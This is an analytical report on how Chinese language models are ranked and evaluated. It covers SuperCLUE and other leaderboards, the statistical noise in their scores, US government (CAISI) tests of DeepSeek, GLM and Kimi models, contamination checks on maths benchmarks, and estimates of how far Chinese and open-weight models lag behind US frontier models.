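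*LLMEval-3* describes a test that draws a new sample for each run from a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust whoever manages them.

The prominent results in reports on flagship models now come mostly from coding, agent tasks and very hard general tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. One reason is that exam benchmarks are saturated. Another is that exam scores are a poor guide to what customers want, as SuperCLUE found by comparing multiple-choice accuracy with users' preferences.

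C-Eval remains useful for testing base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. A base model may ramble when asked for an essay, but on a multiple-choice question a researcher can take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The test also takes little computing power to run. In June 2026, the C-Eval page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 36,900 downloads of the questions.

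Small models still score far below the maximum on C-Eval. Wizwand's *Chinese Language Knowledge and Reasoning on C-Eval*, a ranking from December 2025, lists Qwen3-4B at 78.5%, Qwen3-0.6B at 57.0% and PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B at 46.3%. These gaps are too large to be noise, but they can still mislead. The old Qwen2-1.5B, at 71.3%, beats the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B, at 66.7%. Qwen3-4B also beats the GPT-4 of 2023 by about ten points, but that is not enough to conclude that it is the better model in general.

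## How do Chinese leaderboards such as SuperCLUE rank models?

The leading models all score above 90% on C-Eval, which consists of multiple-choice questions, and few customers ask a chatbot those. Leaderboards are meant to measure something closer to ordinary use. The best-known Chinese one, SuperCLUE, started in May 2023. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) described its first version in *SuperCLUE*. The team came from Westlake University in Hangzhou and from CLUE, a group named after its earlier benchmark for Chinese language models.

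### The 2023 design

The first version had three parts.

- **Battles.** A user of the LangYa Leaderboard, a website named after a television series about heroes competing for first place, typed a question and received answers from two unnamed models. The user then picked the better answer or declared a tie. The site collected about 9,900 votes.
- **Open questions.** The team wrote 30 questions in each of ten categories, such as role-playing, calculation and safety, and added a follow-up to every one, which made 600. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's. A model's score was the share of its answers that GPT-4 considered at least as good.
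- **Multiple choice.** GPT-3.5 turned the 300 opening questions into questions with four options, and people corrected them.

The open and multiple-choice parts use the same 300 opening questions, so any difference in the results comes largely from the format. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions, without follow-ups | Battles won or tied |
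|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.5 | – |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 86.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 85.6 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 72.5 |
| 360 Brain | 56.4 | 28.9 | – |
| MOSS | 41.0 | 27.0 | 69.0 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 80.2 |

Xu and colleagues' main finding was that multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model answers open questions. Seven of the eight Chinese models they compared were within about five points of one another on multiple choice, but their scores on the open questions ranged from 29% to 65%. This evidence is only partly convincing, because with only 300 questions, chance alone moves a multiple-choice score by about three points in either direction, so the test could hardly have separated models that close together.

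The team also looked for the mixture of tests that best predicted users' votes. The best mixture was roughly half multiple-choice and half follow-up questions, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). That number deserves little weight because the published correlations match a calculation on just five models, the same five the team chose the mixture to fit. The calculation leaves out RWKV-world-7B, which did badly on both question sets but respectably in the battles. Adding it lowers the correlation between follow-up questions and votes from 0.90 to 0.71.

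The votes were also an imprecise measure, because a tie counted as a success for both models. The seven models with a published battle score averaged 80%. If they mostly faced one another, around 60% of the battles must have ended in a tie.

The average verdicts of GPT-4, the judge, on the models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of human raters. The paper shows how GPT-4's judging can go wrong with a question that asks how to throw a ball as hard as possible so that it comes back without touching anything. The usual answer is to throw it straight up. GPT-4 preferred a model's answer that recommended putting spin on the ball over another's that mentioned the Earth's gravity.

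### Judges, owners and customers

SuperCLUE had changed a good deal by April 2024, according to *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations. The benchmark's April edition tested 32 Chinese and foreign models on 2,194 questions. Four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The SuperCLUE team then checked the scores for 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found them 93.8% reliable on average.

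A 6% error rate does little harm if the errors affect every model equally, but it matters more if a judge consistently scores one developer's style higher. GPT-4 Turbo was both a judge and the top-ranked model in that edition, more than four points ahead of the best Chinese models. The three other judges would have limited any bias, but not necessarily removed it.

News reports on the 2026 rankings give scores but don't identify who or what judged the answers. A program can presumably mark much of the coding and mathematics, but a person or a model still has to decide whether a long answer contains an invented fact. The reports also don't state how many questions SuperCLUE replaces between editions. In 2023 the team planned to publish its benchmark, which would allow any reused questions to end up in models' training data.

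Less is known about how SuperCLUE is funded. The main text of the 2023 paper names no funder, but it ends with a plan to "provide evaluation services". A machine-written summary of SuperCLUE's report on the first half of 2025, posted under the title *testing*, also mentions evaluation services for the industry. Neither document identifies the customers, so it is unclear whether they include companies whose models SuperCLUE ranks, which would be a conflict of interest.

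闻 (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, listed SuperCLUE among the tests whose scores affect a developer's reputation and even its valuation. Western leaderboards also have commercial interests. In *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”*, the columnist Alter (2026) noted that the company behind Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and concluded that AI evaluation has no truly disinterested third party.

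SuperCLUE also publishes many specialised lists, which lets more companies announce a first place. SenseTime advertised its position on the image-understanding list. In November 2026, the image generator ArtArk topped a SuperCLUE list, and ITBear科技资讯's *国产文生图模型首度登顶全球第一！ArtArk 斩获 SuperCLUE 榜首* (2026) described this in its headline as a Chinese model ranking first in the world.

### The lists of July and November 2026

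The July edition of the general list covered 12 models, all Chinese. 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？千问第一 DeepSeek未进前三* (2026) gives the weights of the list's six tasks. The biggest change from earlier editions was the replacement of the code-writing task with agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps.

The November edition, which TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) reported on the 5th, began with 19 models and included foreign ones. It had five tasks.

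| Task | Weight in July | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 25% | Yes |
| Mathematics | 18% | Yes, perhaps combined with science |
| Science | 16% | No separate task |
| Following precise instructions | 16% | Yes |
| Avoiding hallucination (invented facts) | 16% | Yes |
| Planning agent tasks | 9% | No |
| Handling very long texts | – | Yes |

Two weeks later SuperCLUE added Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Tencent's Hy4, both released that month. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) gives their scores and each model's improvement over its previous version. In the next table, a dash means these three news reports give no score.

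| Model | July | November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon (Google) | – | 73.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | – | 71.76 |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | – | 61.61 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (Moonshot) | – | 61.46 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | – | 61.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | 58.95 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | – | 50.66 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 71.48 | 43.22, for version 0902 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 70.68 | – |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (ByteDance) | 65.95 | 42.06, for version 260915 |
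| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.60 | – |

The 43.22 is a calculation. Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, which was 18.39 points more than its predecessor, so the predecessor must have scored 43.22.

Qwen3.8-Max's first place in July depended on how SuperCLUE weighted the tasks. Kimi-K3 scored 75.79 in agentic coding to Qwen's 68.42, but Qwen averaged about 3.5 points more on the other five tasks. If SuperCLUE had given coding a third of the total instead of a quarter, and reduced the other weights in proportion, Kimi would have come first. A weight of 25% is reasonable, but a company whose customers are mainly programmers might choose a higher one.

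The July list also placed DeepSeek's V4-Flash above its much larger V4-Pro, by 65.6 to 64.4. A database that estimated model size or training compute from SuperCLUE scores would put these two in the wrong order.

### Why the editions don't form a trend

The highest Chinese score on SuperCLUE's general list was 71.53 in March 2026, 71.48 in July and 61.61 in November. The test changed over this period, so the scores don't mean that Chinese AI stood still for four months and then got much worse.

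Qwen3.8-Max is the clearest evidence. It scored 71.48 points in July, but a version of the same model scored 43.22 in November, a fall of 28 points. The November version has the suffix 0902, which presumably stands for 2 September, so it is an update of the model that SuperCLUE tested in July. It would be very strange for an update to cut a flagship model's score by two-fifths, although developers do sometimes make a model worse at something by accident. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, also tested in a newer version, fell by 24 points.

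The scores on individual tasks fit this explanation. According to 快科技, Qwen3.8-Max was far ahead of the other Chinese models at avoiding hallucination in July. In November, Qwen4-Max scored 73.61 on that task, 40.56 points more than its predecessor, which therefore scored only 33.05. The November questions were probably much harder, or the marking was stricter.

Time limits also affected the results. In November, Qwen3.8-Max-0902 ran out of time on 69% of the coding tasks and Tencent's Hy4-Preview on 27%, while their successors finished every task. Some of the improvement in coding may therefore reflect greater speed, which customers value, rather than an ability to solve harder problems. Qwen4-Max also cost about 1.90 yuan per question, 87% less than its predecessor.

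Adding the same number of points to every November score wouldn't reliably correct for the harder test. Qwen would need 28 points and Doubao 24, and neither is exactly the model that SuperCLUE tested in July. It would be better for SuperCLUE to keep a few unchanged models in every edition. Since their abilities stay the same, any change in their scores would come from the test or from chance.

Comparisons within one edition are more reliable. In November, Gemini-4-Argon scored 12 points higher than the best Chinese model on the same five tasks. The July list has no foreign models, so readers can't tell from the two lists whether the gap grew or shrank between editions.

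### How much of a score is luck?

SuperCLUE's November rules treat models within one point of each other as tied, so Qwen4-Max, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Hy4 share first place among the Chinese models. One point is a narrow margin for a test with so few tasks.

The news reports don't give the number of coding tasks, but the scores suggest it was probably 26. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69%, which is 15 out of 26. Each beat its predecessor by 15.38 points, which is 4 tasks out of 26. The two timeout rates, 69.23% and 26.92%, are 18 and 7 out of 26. A test with 52 tasks would also fit, but only if all of these task counts were even.

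The number 26 is thus an inference, and the scoring may have been more complicated than a count of passes. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 would have passed 11 tasks and run out of time on 18, which adds up to 29, more than 26. Perhaps a model could run out of time and still get credit for code it had already written.

Treating the tasks as a random sample of all similar tasks, and each one as a simple pass or fail, the standard error is:

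√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.577 × 0.423 / 26) ≈ 0.097

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on this sample and its score on an unlimited supply of such tasks. It is 9.7 points, so a different set of 26 tasks could easily have given Qwen4-Max 48% or 67%.

Even the four-task improvement over the previous version could be due to chance. Suppose the new model solved everything the old one did, plus four more tasks. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks would have been as likely to favour the old model as the new one, and all four would favour the same model, old or new, one time in eight.

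The coding score is only part of the total, so its sampling error has a smaller effect there. That error would move the total by about 2.4 points if coding still counted for a quarter, or 1.9 if all five tasks counted equally. The other four tasks have errors of their own, so the total is probably uncertain by more than two points. That makes the order of Qwen4-Max, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Hy4 meaningless, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, less than three points behind them, may well belong in the same group. The 12-point gap to Gemini-4-Argon is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

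The July coding test was different, because Kimi-K3's score of 75.79% doesn't fit 26 tasks. If each task was run once, the smallest number that fits is 95, with 72 passes, and the standard error would be 4.4 points. But SuperCLUE could also have run 19 tasks five times each, in which case luck would matter about as much as it did in November.

SuperCLUE seems to measure its one-point margin for ties from the best score in each group, so a model can lose a place because of a third model's score. Hy4-Preview scored 42.96 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro 42.06, less than a point apart, but TechWeb lists Hy4-Preview in fourth or fifth place and Doubao in joint sixth.

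Few benchmarks handle this well. Alter cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that comparisons between models rarely include a statistical test. Adding tasks wouldn't solve everything, because the marking can also be wrong. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs of eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known American coding test, neighbouring models in the top ten differed by less than the test's own errors. Hu recommends giving credit for how good a solution is, because a plain pass or fail discards much of that information.

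### OpenCompass, FlagEval and Hong Kong

Research institutions run three other Chinese rankings, including OpenCompass (司南), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These two institutions receive government support and develop models themselves, so they are not complete outsiders, although their models seldom compete for first place.

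OpenCompass's January 2026 list covered 26 Chinese and foreign models. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview came first (司南, *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年丨大语言模型1月最新榜单揭晓*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max were in the top ten.

The third operator is the HKU Business School AI Evaluation Lab, at the University of Hong Kong. It doesn't sell a language model, which makes it the most independent of these operators, though it has some business links. In May 2026 it signed a non-binding agreement to explore research with JIANAI, an Australian company that provides AI infrastructure for the life sciences. Its 2026 report on image understanding, *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*, has eight authors, one of whom works for the Chinese financial technology company Linklogis.

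The Hong Kong lab's methods have improved over time. HKU Business School's *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)* describes an early ranking of 14 models, in which a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better of two answers. This model was a weak judge even for its time. For the 2026 image report, the lab wrote original questions designed to prevent cheating and worked with human experts to evaluate 28 models.

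| Ranking | Operator | Questions | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE | The CLUE team, originally with Westlake University | Its own; in 2023 the team planned to publish them | In November 2026 but not in July |
| OpenCompass | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | A mixture of public benchmarks and its own | Yes |
| FlagEval | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | A mixture of public benchmarks and its own | Yes |
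| Hong Kong rankings | HKU Business School | Varies by test, from partly public to original | Yes |

The secrecy of test questions can vary a lot within one institution. HKU Business School's language test draws on news articles, well-known public benchmarks and questions collected from users, according to its *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets*. For the 2025 reasoning test, the lab wrote or thoroughly reworked 90% of the questions and took the rest from recent school exams and existing datasets, so contamination should affect the reasoning scores less than the language scores.

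Fudan University's LLMEval project, which uses a private question bank, goes further than any of the four. Its questions come from undergraduate homework and exams that the project describes as non-public. The team tested nearly 60 models over 30 months, and the follow-up paper, *LLMEval-Fair* (2026), reports contamination that fixed-question tests can't detect. A ranking that reuses published questions may therefore be affected by contamination that its operator can't detect.

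### Where the rankings disagree

The Hong Kong lab's 2025 results show how much rankings depend on the subject of the test. Several of the tests included ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in its thinking mode.

- On reasoning about Chinese text, Doubao was first of 36 models with 93 points, just ahead of GPT-5 in its automatic mode.
- On reasoning that combines text and images, it shared fourth place with 85 points. GPT-5 in its thinking mode led with 91, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, reported.
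- On olympiad problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led, and the lab found that Chinese models still fell short. These results are in *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* (2025).
- On avoiding hallucination, the Doubao 1.5 Pro models were the best Chinese entries among 37 models, but *警惕 AI“信口开河”* describes a significant gap between them and the leaders, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus.

A journalist could cite the first result as evidence that China had overtaken the United States in reasoning, or the third as evidence of the opposite, even though both came from the same laboratory in the same year.

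According to the machine-written summary of SuperCLUE's report on the first half of 2025, American models such as o3 stood out in reasoning, while a newer Doubao model stood out in avoiding hallucination. This is nearly the reverse of Hong Kong's results on Chinese text and hallucination, partly because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period SuperCLUE covered. The two organisations also tested different versions of Doubao and wrote different questions.

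At the start of August 2026, IT之家 reported that Qwen3.8-Max was fifth on Arena, which ranks models by user votes, with 1496 points, and Kimi K3 was 13th with 1485. They were in the same order on SuperCLUE's July list. Arena's scores use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. An 11-point lead means that users would prefer Qwen to Kimi about 51.6% of the time, so the eight places between them reflect a difference that few users would notice.

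By November the two rankings had diverged. SuperCLUE scored Kimi-K3.1-Pro 18 points above Qwen3.8-Max-0902, and GLM-5.3 seven points above it. In the Arena list that IT之家 published on 23 November, Qwen3.8-Max ranked 26th, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 29th and GLM 5.3 in 30th. Qwen led Kimi by only two points, well within the margin of error, so Arena's users saw practically no difference between two models that SuperCLUE scored far apart.

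Arena may have used a different version of Qwen3.8-Max, but the two tests also measure different things. SuperCLUE penalises a model that runs out of time on a coding job or loses track of a very long document. Arena's votes reflect users' taste, mostly on shorter questions. SuperCLUE's coding and long-text scores, preferably read alongside the number of tasks, are therefore more useful for choosing a model to work through a large codebase, while Arena is more relevant to a company that wants a pleasant chatbot.

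## Do Chinese scores hold up when outsiders run the tests?

Chinese developers seem to report their scores accurately, but their models tend to do worse on tests that the developers didn't choose and couldn't study in advance. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested in April 2026, the month it was released. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

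The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark results. DeepSeek's own estimate for reasoning was more modest, at three to six months.

### The nine benchmarks

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
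| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
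| All | Overall capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI built the test and has not published it. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and its semi-private set belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult cybersecurity challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro's score on it is an estimate from a subset of the challenges.

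V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and tied it on one of those six, a mathematics contest. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience. On the other three benchmarks, the two held-out tests and the cybersecurity test, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points and Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17. Someone who saw only the first six results could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was a couple of months behind.

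CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its set-up for mistakes, it repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result. That is only one score, but V4 Pro also did well on the other familiar public tests. The disagreement therefore came from the choice of tests, not from false numbers. That choice wasn't necessarily dishonest, since DeepSeek couldn't have run PortBench.

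### What a 460-point gap means

The overall scores come from a method inspired by item response theory, a family of techniques from educational testing. CAISI calculates the chance p that a model solves a task with the same formula as the Rasch model in the GAOKAO-Eval study:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is again the model's ability, and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some that are not in the table. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

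GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds on any given task are higher by a factor of:

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time (12.5 / 13.5). The gap in percentage points depends on how hard the task is. When V4 Pro's success rate is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%, and when V4 Pro's is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 58%. Allowing for the margins of error, GPT-5.5's odds are probably between 10 and 16 times V4 Pro's.

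These figures apply to single tasks. Differences between benchmark scores look smaller because a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can solve. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the scores of 79% and 46% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of only 4.4.

The formula also gives each model a single ability score for everything from algebra to cybersecurity. That describes V4 Pro poorly, because the model matched GPT-5.5 in one contest and fell far behind elsewhere. The fit should still be better than the poor one in GAOKAO-Eval, because CAISI estimates difficulty from the models' own results instead of using ratings for human candidates. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance.

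The eight-month figure also depends on the weighting. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, so it probably counted for about as much as the three mathematics contests together. If CAISI had weighted every benchmark equally, V4 Pro would have appeared closer to the frontier.

### Objections to the evaluation

Readers outside the US government can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks happen to favour American models or some are faulty. CAISI has promised a detailed description. It also committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which should prevent it from picking the tests on which DeepSeek did worst. The selection of that set could still be biased, but V4 Pro did just as badly on two tests that other organisations helped create, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity challenges.

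ARC-AGI-2 has a different weakness, which is that its tasks could leak. They are "semi-private", meaning that a limited number of outsiders may have seen them, and testing a closed model involves sending them to its developer's servers. Any leak would probably help the American companies and make the gap look larger than it is.

The US government also has a stake in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release about three earlier DeepSeek models, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The testing centre belongs to Lutnick's department and, according to the release, is a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. That is a good reason to want confirmation from elsewhere, and there is some. Private benchmarks run by other organisations also show a long lag for Chinese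 models, and even China's SuperCLUE put Google's best model 12 points ahead of the best Chinese one in November 2026.

The cost comparison is the part of the evaluation most open to criticism. CAISI compared V4 Pro with a single US model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The price filter removed the models many customers would be replacing if they switched to DeepSeek, so the comparison couldn't show how much they might save.

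CAISI's defence is that it makes sense to compare prices only at similar levels of ability, and the two models' overall scores were indeed close, at 800 and 749. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The prices explain much of that spread:

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the system has stored from earlier | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
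| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for text it reads for the first time but only a fifth as much for text it rereads, and agents reread text constantly. The result was also better for DeepSeek than in September 2025, when NIST reported that one US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. The centre would probably not have published the later comparison if it only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad.

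### Kimi and GLM in government tests

CAISI had tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which was less than three months older. Kimi scored about seven points higher than V3.1 on each of two mathematics tests but only 1.4 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified. It beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests, 93.1% to 91.8%, but trailed it on SWE-Bench Verified, 56.2% to 63.0%. As with V4 Pro, the gap was small or absent in mathematics and larger in long practical tasks.

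Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But it scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI again reproduced the developer's own results, this time on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest.

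Small details of the set-up can change scores considerably. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai specifying how the model should lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. Outsiders who test a Chinese model carelessly can therefore underestimate it, and a gap of a few points between a developer's score and an outsider's is not evidence of cheating.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts the lag behind the United States at about six months, two months shorter than for V4 Pro. At least part of this apparent progress may come from the change of tests. GLM-5.2 was within about two points of V4 Pro on every test they shared except the cybersecurity one, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench. The July set of benchmarks also had no abstract-reasoning test, while V4 Pro had been hurt by a weak result on ARC-AGI-2.

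A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the British and American governments' testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint first look at its cybersecurity skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model clearly below the leading US models and above GLM-5.2. The estimate of its overall cybersecurity ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark. Britain's participation makes the result a little less dependent on one government, but the assessment covers only cybersecurity, so it can't show how far Kimi K3 was behind the leading US models in general.

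### New mathematics questions

Another way to check scores is to give models new questions of the same kind and see how far the scores fall. In 2024 the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. It had people write roughly 1,200 new questions, called GSM1k, in the same style and at the same difficulty. The leading American models did almost as well on them as on the old ones. A version of Yi, from the Chinese startup 01.AI, fell by eight points, a quarter of its score and the largest drop in the study. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral also showed signs of overfitting, which means that a model has learned the test instead of the skill.

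Yearly exams supply new questions that nobody has to write specially to test AI models. A late-2025 post on a personal blog compared the scores Artificial Analysis had recorded for models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. Human candidates did about 4% better on the 2025 paper, so it wasn't harder. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Relative change |
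|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 84.0 | 82.0 | −2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 89.3 | 76.0 | −15% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 69.3 | 57.0 | −18% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 84.7 | 61.0 | −28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 88.7 | 87.7 | −1% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 90.3 | 88.3 | −2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 43.7 | 34.7 | −21% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15.0 | 6.0 | −60% |

The seven Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score (13.7 points), and the 12 Western models lost 10% (4.5 points). Without GPT-4o, whose low 2024 score inflated its percentage loss, the Western average would be 6%.

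The p-value was 0.09, which means that if Chinese and Western models were alike in this respect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because three of the seven Chinese entries are DeepSeek models and two are versions of Kimi K2, so the seven aren't independent.

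Two other groups had also tested models on both papers. In tests by GAIR, a research group in Shanghai, Chinese models' scores fell by an average of 19.4% and Western models' by 15.6%. In tests by the company Vals AI, the average drops were nearly the same, at 11.2% for Chinese models and 10.8% for Western ones. Both groups tested many weaker models, whose scores are noisy, but that doesn't make their results evidence for the original finding.

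The comparison also doesn't show why a model's score fell. Training on the 2024 questions would explain a drop, but so would training on a narrow set of very similar problems. Many of the models came out after the 2025 paper was public and could have been trained on that too, which would have hidden part of the effect. Qwen3-235B's score dropped only slightly, so an average for "Chinese models" is a poor guide to any particular one.

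### Why estimates of the lag run from two months to ten

For years up to 2025, the standard reference is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago the leading US model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The average lag was seven months. The longest was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and the shortest was four months.

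The data end in December 2025, before DeepSeek V4. By then, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. o3 scored 146.8, and the best Chinese models scored about 145. These scores are uncertain, and the range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, includes the scores of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The seven-month average therefore describes the three years well but is much less reliable for any single model.

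A newer Epoch AI calculation compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Since January 2026, the open models have been behind by an average of four months, or eight points. Most leading open models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable substitute for a measure of China's lag, though it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. The four-month figure does not show that the earlier seven-month lag shrank, because the two figures compare different groups. An earlier edition of the open-versus-closed comparison put the gap at three months and seven points, so by that measure it had grown slightly.

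Estimates based on Artificial Analysis' tests give the shortest lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart of 324 open models, matches each one with the first closed model to get the same score on the company's Intelligence Index. V4 Pro is matched with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, for a lag of 2.2 months, the smallest the chart has recorded. The lag for GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months. The US government put V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six.

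The most recent estimate comes from Raschka's blog post *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its Intelligence Index, so Raschka used its Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

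That number depends heavily on the date. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it grew by a day every day after that, though neither model changed. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's own service since 23 October, and counting from that day gives a lag of 52 days. All three figures are correct, so an analyst should state whether a lag refers to the day of release or the day of writing. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

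The type of test explains much better than dates do why V4 Pro is two months behind in one comparison and eight in another. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, collected about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Repeating the analysis with only Chinese open models gave nearly the same results for the period since July 2024.

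The method measures the time between the first closed model passing a given score, such as 30%, and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months. When an open model passes several scores at once, closed models can have passed some of them earlier than others. The average gap may therefore be longer than the time since a closed model first matched the open model overall. This affects public and private tests alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

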